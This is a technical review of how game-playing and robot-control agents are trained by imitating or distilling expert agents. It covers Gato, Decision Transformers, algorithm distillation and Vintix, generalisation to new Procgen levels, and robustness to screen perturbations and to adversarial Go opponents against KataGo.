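In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, actions and images into inputs for Gato, a DeepMind transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. They split text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. Button presses were already whole numbers, but they scaled continuous quantities, such as the torque at a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1 and rounded them to one of 1,024 levels. They cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted each patch into a form the transformer could process.

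In Pong, the sequence starts with the patches of one screen, followed by a separator, the teacher's button press and the patches of the next screen. The model trains to reduce

L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l, and mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for observations. For each action, this is the usual behaviour-cloning penalty. The model doesn't have to predict the next screen, and Gato's sequences contain no rewards. During play, Gato generates the tokens of an action, the environment carries the action out, and the next observation joins the sequence.

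### Gato against its experts

Gato's teachers were specialist reinforcement learning agents at or near the state of the art. Reed and colleagues recorded them during training and kept the episodes that earned at least 80 per cent of the expert's return. These recordings made up about 85 per cent of Gato's training data, and the rest was text and images.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, or about three quarters. (The control datasets listed in the paper contain 596 tasks.) Gato rarely matched an expert. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, it scored above 50 on 44 of 45 tasks and above 80 on 35, but above 90 on only three.

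Reed and colleagues also helped Gato in these tests by starting each one with part of a successful demonstration. They did this because many tasks have the same controls and similar observations, so these don't always show which task to do. They had prepared Gato for this by putting an excerpt from another episode of the same task before a quarter of its training sequences.

Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, though the agents it imitated still played better. A transformer of the same size trained only on the 51 Atari games reached the human average in 44, and in the other seven, the agents it imitated had also scored below that average. So a transformer with Gato's design can learn to play Atari much better than Gato did. Gato may have done worse because its network also had to learn hundreds of other tasks. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data,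 so the specialist may have done better because it trained on more Atari data.

### Asking for a high score

Gato's training data left out most of the experts' poor play. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) kept all the play recorded while DQNs learned 41 Atari games, from first attempts to expert level. A network that clones such data will reproduce the poor play along with the good. Lee and colleagues avoided this by including in the sequence how well each stretch of play turned out.

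Each time step has 39 tokens, made up of 36 image patches, the return from that point on, the action and the reward. The researchers reduced rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and rounded returns to whole numbers between −20 and 100. The model sees four steps at a time, or 156 tokens, and learns to predict the returns, actions and rewards. Because the action comes after the return, the model learns which actions tend to accompany high or low returns.

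In the original Decision Transformer, a person specifies the return the agent should aim for, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. Lee and colleagues' model first predicts how likely each return is, and the program then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

Here R_low is −20, R_high is 100 and κ is 10. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional 12 points of return therefore multiplies a return's weight by e, or about 2.7. Suppose that the model considers only three returns possible, and that a certain good move is more common in play that led to the higher ones:

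| Return | Predicted probability | Weight relative to a return of 10 | Probability after the shift | How often the good move was played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1 | 3% | 20% |
| 40 | 30% | 12.2 | 19% | 50% |
| 70 | 10% | 148.4 | 78% | 90% |

A model that clones the data plays the good move 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 80 per cent after the shift. The original prediction still matters. If the model also assigned a probability of one in 100,000 to a return of 100, the shift would raise that probability to only about 0.1 per cent. The program repeats this procedure at every step, and training doesn't change.

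The largest model, with 200 million parameters, scored 126 per cent of human performance, compared with 101 per cent for its training data. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The same transformer trained as a plain behaviour cloner did worse than the return-conditioned version in 31 of the 41 games. In Seaquest, for example, the cloner scored 1,176 points and the return-conditioned version scored 5,174. In smaller models, cloning improved when the researchers kept only the best tenth of the episodes, but it still fell short of the return-conditioned model trained on all of them.

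This doesn't show that the student beat the finished agents behind its data, because the 101 per cent includes their play as beginners. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on a single game were still the strongest. In several games, the student's best attempts beat the best score in the data. However, the 126 per cent comes from one training run, and five runs of a model with 40 million parameters averaged 95 per cent, below the data's 101 per cent. The average also hides some complete failures. In Bank Heist, the large model scored 5 points, while a network that learned all the games jointly by reinforcement learning scored 1,070.

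### Copying a learner

Both models copy what agents do at a certain level of skill. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy how agents improve. They saved the whole training histories of reinforcement learning agents, each learning its own task, and trained a transformer to predict every action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. The context covered several episodes, so it could show the agent improving.

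In one task, Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid. It sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. An untrained agent wanders at first, then starts to go straight to the goal after finding it a few times. To predict the agent's actions across this history, a student has to infer from earlier episodes what the agent has learned and how it will use that. In a new room, the student can then search until it gets a reward and return to the same place, although its weights never change.

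A student that copies only fully trained experts sees no examples of searching, because each expert has already learned where the goal is. Laskin and colleagues trained such a student as a control, and in most of their tasks it did not improve over repeated episodes.

Other tests make it hard to explain the improvement as a memorised solution:

- One set of tasks had 6,561 combinations of a hidden key and a hidden door, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The student played nearly optimally on mostly unseen combinations.
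- In a gambling task with ten levers, the odd-numbered levers usually paid best during training and the even-numbered ones during testing. The student still found the good levers, nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied.
- When the researchers filled the context with a weak agent's play, the control student continued at about the same level. The student that had copied whole histories improved until it was nearly optimal.
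- The student needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. With much shorter contexts, it couldn't compare one attempt with the next.

The student also needed fewer steps to learn than the agents it imitated. Most of those agents had pooled the experience of many copies playing in parallel, while the student imitated the history of a single copy. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain from an agent without parallel copies by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, which made its improvement look faster. The original agents still had slightly higher final scores.

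These students learned something more general than a list of solutions, but only within narrow families of tasks that differ mainly in where the reward is. The method also requires the context to hold several episodes, which is difficult in long games.

### From JAT to Vintix

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, built JAT, an open model similar to Gato with about a sixth of its parameters. JAT packs each observation and its reward into a single token, so its context covers far more time steps. It learns by behaviour cloning and needs no demonstration at test time. It also learns to predict the next observation. In a test on six tasks, giving this prediction a small weight in training raised JAT's score from 94.5 to 99.1 per cent of the experts' score.

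Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, applied Laskin and colleagues' idea to 87 tasks in robotics and industrial control. Real training histories are expensive to collect, so they made artificial ones by mixing random noise into a finished expert's actions:

action = (1 − ε) × expert's action + ε × random action

As ε falls from 1 to 0, the recording changes from random to expert play. If the expert torque is 0.8 and the random torque is −0.4, the robot applies their average, 0.2, when ε is 0.5. The researchers also trained a control model of the same design on expert play alone. The table gives average scores as percentages of the experts' scores.

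| Domain | JAT | Control model, expert play only | Vintix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 99.0 | – | – |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | 84.8 | about 80 | 97 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 65.5 | about 80 | 95 |
| Atari | 14.1 | – | – |

The comparison between JAT and Vintix is rough, because the experts and the averaging methods differ. JAT's Atari score, for example, is the average for the middle half of the games, and its ordinary mean is 31 per cent. A high percentage of an expert's score also doesn't guarantee strong play, since some of the experts were weak. JAT's expert for the game Asterix scored about 3,700 points, while the best agents have scored nearly a million.

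The comparison between Vintix and its control is more informative. The control was trained only on good play, while Vintix's training data also included the results of bad actions and many examples of recovering from them. Vintix starts each test without any context and improves over repeated episodes. When Polubarov and colleagues removed rewards from its training and testing, its scores fell. They conclude that Vintix does reinforcement learning in context. But the artificial histories it trained on did not show an agent learning, and it was tested on tasks from its training. It may have used the rewards mainly to identify the task, so that it could then reproduce the expert policy it had already learned.

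In *Vintix II*, which relies more on recognition, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains. They again recorded noisy play, but labelled each situation with the action the expert would have taken there, as DAgger does for situations the student reaches. They also shuffled the steps in the context so the model couldn't copy a learner's progress over time. From the first episode, the model played almost as well as the experts on the training tasks in four of the domains.

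### Transfer or storage?

A model trained on many tasks could store hundreds of separate policies and select the right one, or it could use what it learns on one task to do better on another. Either kind of model could score well on its training tasks, so performance on new tasks is better evidence of which kind it is.

Vintix did poorly on five new Meta-World tasks, reaching 35, 21, 19, 1 and −4 per cent of the experts' scores, an average of 14. (The paper's text gives 47 per cent for the second task, unlocking a door.) It did much better on variants of familiar tasks, such as controlling the same simulated body under slightly stronger gravity, where it came close to the expert. Polubarov and colleagues point out that 87 training tasks is a small number compared with earlier work on simpler problems.

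Reed and colleagues excluded four tasks from a smaller version of Gato's training, then fine-tuned the model on a few demonstrations of each. They compared it with models that had first trained on less varied data or had no earlier training:

- To swing up a pole on a cart and to assemble parts with a robot arm, the model trained on everything learned best, ahead of one trained only on similar tasks.
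- To collect apples in a 3D world, training on that world's other tasks was enough, and adding other domains made no visible difference.
- In Atari boxing, no earlier training helped, and the model that started from random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

The first result is evidence of transfer between domains, and the last suggests that broad training can also hurt performance. Reed and colleagues also fine-tuned the full Gato to stack a blue block on a green one with a real robot arm. It had previously seen only red blocks stacked on blue ones. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on demonstrations of the new task. Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations, which may account for part of the difference.

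Lee and colleagues found that training on 41 Atari games helped models learn five new ones. They fine-tuned models on 1 per cent of the usual data for each new game, and their return-conditioned transformer did best on all five. Their only comparison without earlier training used a different method, conservative Q-learning, so it doesn't show how much the transformer gained from the other 41 games. But the conservative Q-learning model also did better when it had trained on those games first, which is a fairer test because the method is the same.

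Vintix II has the strongest results on new tasks without any change to the weights. It was tested on 46 new tasks, with 2,500 steps of expert play as context. In four of the ten domains, which cover driving, building energy and other control problems, it reached between 78 and 102 per cent of the experts' scores. It also scored much higher than Vintix on the new Meta-World tasks. Vintix II had more than twice as many training tasks, but it was also about three times as large and used a different training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra tasks alone. Because the expert play showed it what to do, these scores are evidence that it can imitate a new expert quickly, but not that it can discover a solution.

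Training on many tasks therefore seems to have brought some transfer between related ones, but stored expert behaviour can explain much of what these models do on their training tasks. Transfer between very different domains is less certain. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework, and Gallouédec and colleagues wrote two years later that they knew of no work demonstrating generalisation across domains. Gato's pole and assembly results are a partial exception.

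Broad knowledge can also come from outside the control tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) took a model already trained on text and images and trained it to act. In a simulated object-picking task, this agent succeeded 83 per cent of the time in scenes it had never seen, more often than a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state.

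## Does a student cope with unfamiliar situations as well as its teacher?

A newly initialized student trained to copy a finished teacher can sometimes outscore it on levels neither has seen. This is most likely when the teacher trained on very few levels, or when the student learns what the teacher would do in a wide range of situations. Students that learn only from recordings of the teacher's actions usually do worse than the teacher on new levels, but they tend to do worse on familiar levels too.

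### Testing on new levels

The Atari tests from human starting positions changed where a game began, but not the game itself. A harder test is to train an agent on a fixed set of levels and score it on others. Much of this work uses Procgen, the benchmark of program-generated levels on which Spigler tested his students. Each of its 16 games keeps the same basic rules from level to level while the layout changes. The generalisation gap measures how much an agent loses when the levels are new:

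gap = average return on training levels − average return on new levels

A student's score can drop less than its teacher's between training levels and new ones, even though the student plays the new levels worse. If a teacher earns 10 points on training levels and 6 on new ones, while its student earns 7 and 5, the student's drop is half as large but its score on new levels is still lower. Spigler's same-size students that trained without reward showed this pattern.

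A student could generalise better than the network it copies, because in these experiments it learns from the teacher's choices only on the training levels. It has to generalise to new levels by itself, so it may avoid mistakes the teacher makes there or make new ones.

### Moving targets

During reinforcement learning, the training data keeps changing. Early on, an agent sees only situations near the start of a level. As it improves, it reaches new situations, and it can expect more reward from the old ones because it now plays better from them. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning from the early, outdated data permanently affects the network.

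The researchers first tested the idea on image classification, where they could control how the training data changed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, and altered the data during the first 1,000 passes. In one version, the network started with a small part of the data and received the rest gradually. In the other two, it started with wrong labels, which the researchers gradually corrected. They then trained every network for 1,500 passes through the complete, correct data. These networks were almost as accurate on the training images as a network that had correct data throughout, but significantly less accurate on new images.

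Igl and colleagues then trained a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images, without using the true labels. On new images, the copy was as accurate as a network whose data had never changed. The damaged network's answers on the training images were therefore good enough to learn from, even though that network generalised poorly.

Their explanation is that a network reuses features it has already learned if they are at all useful. To test this, they varied how badly they spoiled the early data. Early features that supported only about 30 per cent accuracy on the real task did little lasting harm, but features that supported about 60 per cent led to a marked loss. The network apparently replaced useless features but kept mediocre ones, which a fresh student does not start with.

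Igl and colleagues applied this to game agents with a method called Iterated Relearning (ITER). From time to time, a new network learns to copy the current agent's action probabilities and value estimates, then replaces the agent and continues reinforcement learning. After training on 500 levels of each of six Procgen games, agents that used PPO with ITER scored higher on average on new levels than agents that used PPO alone. In Climber, scores rose on new levels but not on training levels, as one would expect if the new network had better features rather than more practice.

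However, the new network also learned from reward while it copied, and the weight on copying fell to zero during each round. Removing the reward terms lowered performance. ITER's results therefore support starting again with a fresh network, but they don't show that copying alone would be enough.

### Jagged value estimates

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the problem to temporal-difference learning, which DQNs use to estimate returns. This method adjusts each state's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

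Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 10 points too low. The target for each state is then 9.9 points too low, so the update detects an error of only 0.1. Now suppose the estimates are alternately 10 points too high and 10 points too low from one state to the next. A state whose estimate is 10 too high has a target that is 9.9 too low, and the update detects an error of 19.9. It therefore corrects the alternating error about 200 times as fast as the uniform one. For a table with a separate entry for each state, and a fixed policy, the general formula is

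remaining error = initial error × exp(−t(1 − γλ))

Here t is training time, and λ describes the pattern of the error. λ is 1 for an error that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that reverses at every step.

Neural networks normally learn broad patterns first and details later. Lyle and colleagues argue that temporal-difference learning works against this by making the network fit sharp differences between states before it has learned the overall pattern. The network then learns to treat each state separately. To measure this, they updated a network on one situation and checked how much its predictions for others changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained DQNs behaved more like lookup tables than networks with random weights did.

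A student that copies a finished agent skips value learning. Lyle and colleagues trained PPO teachers on only 10 levels of each Procgen game. PPO learns a policy directly, but in these teachers the policy shared part of its network with a value estimate, so value learning could still affect it. New networks then learned to match the teachers' action probabilities on the teachers' own games. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels was consistently as small for the students as for the teachers, or smaller. In five games (BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber), the students also scored significantly higher on new levels.

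These students received no reward, so their results are better evidence for copying than ITER's. The results can't show which explanation is right, because a student that copies a fixed teacher avoids both moving targets and temporal-difference learning. Lyle and colleagues credit both explanations.

One experiment tested students of DQN teachers on Atari games by adding random noise to the screen or blending two screens together. The students changed their actions less often than the teachers did. Students that learned only the teacher's chosen actions were the most consistent, ahead of those that copied its value estimates, and they roughly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. However, random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack.

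### A bound on the student's loss

Neither explanation identifies which situations a student should train on. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) derives an answer for tasks with a symmetry.

Their example is a robot arm with two joints that has to bring its hand to a target. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target, and the arm always starts in the same pose relative to the target. Every case is therefore a rotated copy of every other, and the same torques solve them all. A student might train with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then have to cope with any position. For such tasks, the bound is

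J* − J_student ≤ K (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

J* is the return of the best possible policy in new cases, and J_student is the student's return in those cases. The student is an average of N networks that start from different random weights and copy the same teacher. κ is the largest distance from any new case to its nearest training case. For rotations, it equals 2 sin(δ/2), where δ is the largest angle between a new position and its nearest training position. This gives 1.41 for two evenly spaced training positions, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network design and the data, and C₂ also depends on the initial weights and on how certain the bound should be.

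The proof has three steps. An infinite number of networks, averaged together, would give nearly the same answer in a new case as in the matching training case, with an error of at most κC₁. An average of N networks differs from that infinite average by at most C₂/√N, with a chosen probability. The factor K then converts errors in the student's actions into lost return:

K = L_R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π)))

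L_R, L_T and L_π limit how much the reward, the next state and the student's action can change when their inputs change slightly.

According to the bound, a student should generalise better if it trains on more closely spaced cases or averages more networks. Averaging a hundred networks reduces the bound's second term to a tenth but leaves the first unchanged. The teacher has to be optimal in the training cases but can be arbitrarily bad in all others.

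The bound assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that γL_T(1 + L_π) is less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and L_T is 1, meaning that small differences between states need not shrink over time, L_π must be below about 0.01. The student's action could then hardly depend on the situation. The second condition rules out most tasks in which small errors grow, as when the kart drifts off the track. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore take ideas from the bound and test them in tasks that break its assumptions.

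### More students or more positions

In the arm task, both ideas worked. The table shows average returns over 20 runs.

| Training positions | Networks averaged | Return at training positions | Return at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The students performed almost equally well at the training positions, so their training scores did not show how they differed elsewhere. Adding four positions helped more than adding 99 networks did.

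The teacher in this test was a fixed, handwritten sequence of torques that works equally well from every shoulder position, including new ones. The student receives the arm's coordinates and has to learn from examples that rotation doesn't matter. Even the best students did not learn this completely, so in this task distillation lost some of the teacher's ability to generalise.

A second version also varied the arm's starting pose, and its teacher had trained with reinforcement learning on the full range of cases. A single student trained on four cases scored 0.39 on new ones. Adding rotated versions of the starting poses raised the score to 0.48, and adding the same number of random poses instead raised it to 0.49, so the added poses don't seem to need to be exact rotations. But both larger sets had 16 starting cases, so the gains could have come from more variety or just from more data.

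### Four Rooms

Weltevrede and colleagues also used Four Rooms, a grid world where an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. The positions of the doorways, the agent and the goal vary between layouts. They trained the teacher with PPO on 200 layouts, and a separate exploring policy often made the first moves of an episode so the teacher would practise from more varied positions. The teacher scored 0.92 on the training layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones.

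The researchers compared three sets of training data, all from the same 200 layouts. The first contained only the teacher's ordinary play. In the second, the exploring policy played for up to 49 moves before the teacher took over, and the data included only what the teacher did afterwards. The third was an equal mixture of the teacher's play and the exploring policy's.

The student learned the teacher's action probabilities in every situation, regardless of who had reached it. Students trained on either of the two more varied sets scored significantly better on new layouts than those trained on the teacher's ordinary play, and averaging ten students worked better than using one on every set. A single student did not always beat the teacher, as one type averaged 0.72. But ten averaged students trained on the second set did significantly better than the teacher, and their training took only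 about 12 per cent more environment steps than the teacher's. This comparison slightly favours the students, because it sets an average of ten networks against a single teacher.

### Copying answers or recorded actions

The mixed data shows why the teacher's probabilities matter. If the exploring policy wanders into a corner, a distilled student learns how the teacher would get out, while a clone learns to copy the actions that led there. Weltevrede and colleagues found that clones did considerably worse on the mixed data than on the other two sets. Varied situations helped clones only when the recorded actions were the teacher's own.

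These differences did not appear in the ensembles' scores on the training layouts. Every ensemble, cloned or distilled, scored 0.91 or 0.92 there, but scores on new layouts ranged from 0.20 for a cloned ensemble to 0.84 for a distilled one.

Clones can also do worse than their teachers when all the recordings show expert play. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded a million steps of play by PPO experts on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Behaviour cloning beat several offline reinforcement learning methods on both training and new levels, but it was worse than PPO on both. Transformers trained on the same recordings scored close to the ordinary clones on training levels but much worse than them on new ones.

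The clones were already worse than their teachers on the training levels, so part of their shortfall on new levels was a failure to imitate. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with expert recordings, cloning matched PPO in most games, but learning many levels at once was much harder. The lack of the teacher's action probabilities explains at most part of the shortfall, since Spigler's students were given these probabilities and still did worse than their teachers on new Procgen levels.

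Recording ten million steps instead of one million from the same 200 levels raised the clones' scores slightly on both training and new levels, and left the gap between them about the same. But when Mediratta and colleagues kept the total at one million steps and spread them over more levels, up to 100,000, the clones' scores rose significantly on new levels and changed little on training levels. They had retrained the PPO experts on each larger set of levels, so better teachers may have contributed to the gain.

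*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) reports that offline reinforcement learning often performs poorly because the policy generalises badly to situations outside the recordings, and that worse but more varied play can be useful training data. Unlike a clone, offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to tell good actions from bad ones.

Even expert recordings may not teach a clone to combine what it has seen. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) finds that clones that receive a goal as part of their input struggle to reach it from a starting point that never occurs in the same recording. For example, a clone might see one robot go from the hall to the kitchen and another from the kitchen to the garden, yet fail to get from the hall to the garden.

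### Which students keep their teacher's skill?

Copying the teacher without using rewards improved scores on new Procgen levels in several of Lyle and colleagues' games but lowered the average score in Spigler's experiment. The number of training levels may explain the difference. Lyle and colleagues trained their teachers on only 10 levels, while Spigler used 200. A teacher trained on 10 levels can memorise a great deal, which leaves a fresh network much to improve. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither varied the number of levels.

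Adding reward to distillation seems to help a student keep its teacher's skill, as it did in Spigler's Procgen tests and in ITER. Small students are more likely to lose skill, as Spigler's smallest students did in Miner even with reward.

The evidence is broadest for varying the training situations, which helped in the arm task, Four Rooms and Procgen. A distilled student can train on situations from any source, as long as the teacher can choose good actions in them, whereas a clone needs recordings in which someone acted well.

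In most of these tests, the new levels had the same rules and kind of goal as the training levels. The benefits may not extend much beyond such levels. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) found that the smoother networks produced by distillation did not do significantly better on new tasks that differed from the training environment.

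## Does a student withstand adversaries as well as its teacher?

A student can withstand tampering with its input far better than its teacher, but researchers have shown this only for students trained with an added defence. Go programs whose networks copy their own search can lose nearly every game to an opponent trained to exploit them, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether an ordinary distilled student is easier to exploit in this way than its teacher.

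Tampering changes what the agent sees, such as the brightness of the pixels in Pong, without changing the game itself. An exploiting opponent makes only legal moves but steers the game into situations the agent handles badly. A defence against one does not necessarily help against the other.

### Small changes to the screen

An Atari agent typically receives four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A person wouldn't notice if each changed by one brightness level out of 256, but the effects on a network can add up. In the earlier Pong example, the teacher gave "up" a probability of 70 per cent and staying put 20 per cent, a gap of 50 points. If each pixel's change narrows that gap by 0.002 points, together they narrow it by about 56, and the agent no longer goes up.

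An attacker finds the harmful direction for each pixel from the network's gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the choice of action. The simplest attack changes every pixel by the full allowance in one step. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a distillation loss to resist such attacks without training on any. If no pixel x can change by more than ε, then for small changes

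gap under attack ≈ gap without attack − ε Σ |∂gap/∂xᵢ|

A student is therefore safest if its gap is wide and its gradient small. The loss has a term for each:

L = L_gap + β‖∂L_gap/∂x‖, where L_gap = −p(a*)^η × H(other actions)

Here p(a*) is the student's probability for the teacher's preferred action, and H is the entropy of its probabilities for the other actions after they are rescaled to add up to 1. The constants η and β set the balance between the terms. Minimising L_gap raises p(a*) and spreads the remaining probability evenly. A Pong student that gave "up" 70 per cent would give the other two moves 15 per cent each instead of 20 and 10, which widens the gap between its first and second choices from 50 points to 55. The student no longer learns how close the teacher's second choice was to its first, information that had helped students in the first Atari experiments.

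Qu and colleagues trained students on 100,000 situations recorded from each teacher, an improved type of DQN. The table compares the students with a plain DQN and with SA-DQN, which learns from reward but is also penalized for changing its choice when the screen changes slightly. The standard attack uses 10 steps to change pixels by up to one brightness level, and the strong attack uses 50 steps to change them by up to three.

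| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, standard attack | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, standard attack | Student, no attack | Student, standard attack | Student, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 564 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,606 |
| Boxing | 70.9 | 4.8 | – | – | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
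| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 |

Under attack, the students' teachers did about as badly as the plain DQN. They scored almost nothing in Freeway and Road Runner, and −21, the lowest possible score, in Pong. A robust student can therefore learn from a vulnerable teacher. Without an attack, the students roughly matched their teachers in three games but scored lower in Boxing and Road Runner. SA-DQN was about as robust as the students in the four games it played, so distillation isn't the only way to make an agent robust.

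These results may overstate the students' robustness. All the attacks followed the student's gradient, which the loss is designed to make small, so they may have missed damaging changes that exist. Qu and colleagues argue that a wide gap reduces this problem. A better test would include attacks that don't need the student's gradient, such as screens altered using the teacher's gradient.

### A student trained under attack

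Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the student on screens altered by an adversary. The teacher is a DQN that is still learning from reward. The student plays the game and learns to choose the DQN's preferred action. Before each update, the algorithm alters the screen to disturb the student's choice, but the target remains the action the DQN prefers on the unaltered screen.

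Training a DQN directly on attacked screens works badly. In one test that Qu and colleagues cite, it reduced the normal Pong score from 21 to 10, and the agent still lost every point under attack. Standard defences come from image classification, where each image has a correct label. Using a separate student makes these defences easier to apply because the DQN can supply the label.

In Pong, a four-step attack cut an ordinary DQN's score from 20.2 to −20.7, but the student's only from 16.7 to 15.9. In Boxing, the DQN fell from 95.9 to −2.8 and the student from 93.3 to 70.3. A second version of the method can prove that the student would choose the same action for every change to its input within a certain range. That range averaged more than one brightness level in all five games, compared with almost nothing for the DQN. But the guarantee can come with lower scores. This version scored only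 5.1 in Pong, and 5,167 in Road Runner against the DQN's 9,407.

Qu and colleagues understate this method's robustness in their comparison. They list its Bank Heist score under attack as 18.13, which is its Pong score in Fischer and colleagues' results. The correct score is 190.67, which is 80 per cent of its score without an attack, rather than the 8 per cent they calculate.

Fischer and colleagues write that the distillation step alone is not a defence. Neither paper's main comparison includes an ordinary student, trained only to match its teacher, so the gains can't be attributed to copying. The random-noise tests described earlier are at most weak evidence that copying alone would help.

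### Opponents that exploit KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, it trains its network to match the results of its own search, so the search is the teacher and the network is the student. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could run its network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

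The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against the network alone by tricking it into ending the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a deeper flaw, which the original program shared:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
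| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, and its training used only about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of large ring-shaped groups of its own stones. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

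By these figures, the teacher is harder to exploit than the student, since the network alone lost every game and the search did not. But the search relies on the network's evaluations, so it makes many of the same mistakes. Training can preserve these mistakes, because a search misled by the network produces misleading targets, and self-play exposes the error only if one side happens to attack a ring correctly.

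Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. This researcher also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 simulations per move.

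### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the network beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games, even without search. But after the adversary trained further against the defended networks, it won 47 per cent of games against the new version, which used 4,096 simulations.

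In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of those two, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The 27 per cent figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

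| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
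| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row gives a lower limit on how exploitable the program is, because a better adversary might win more often. All these adversaries attacked rings of stones that differed slightly in shape. People handle the variations about equally easily, but the defended networks did not generalise well from one to the next. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw and beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, though it won less often against deeper search.

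The defences still made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the table used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the program it attacked, but it stopped improving once that program searched more deeply. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at deeper search. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or against a population of varied opponents, as AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters.

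### Data, architecture or copying?

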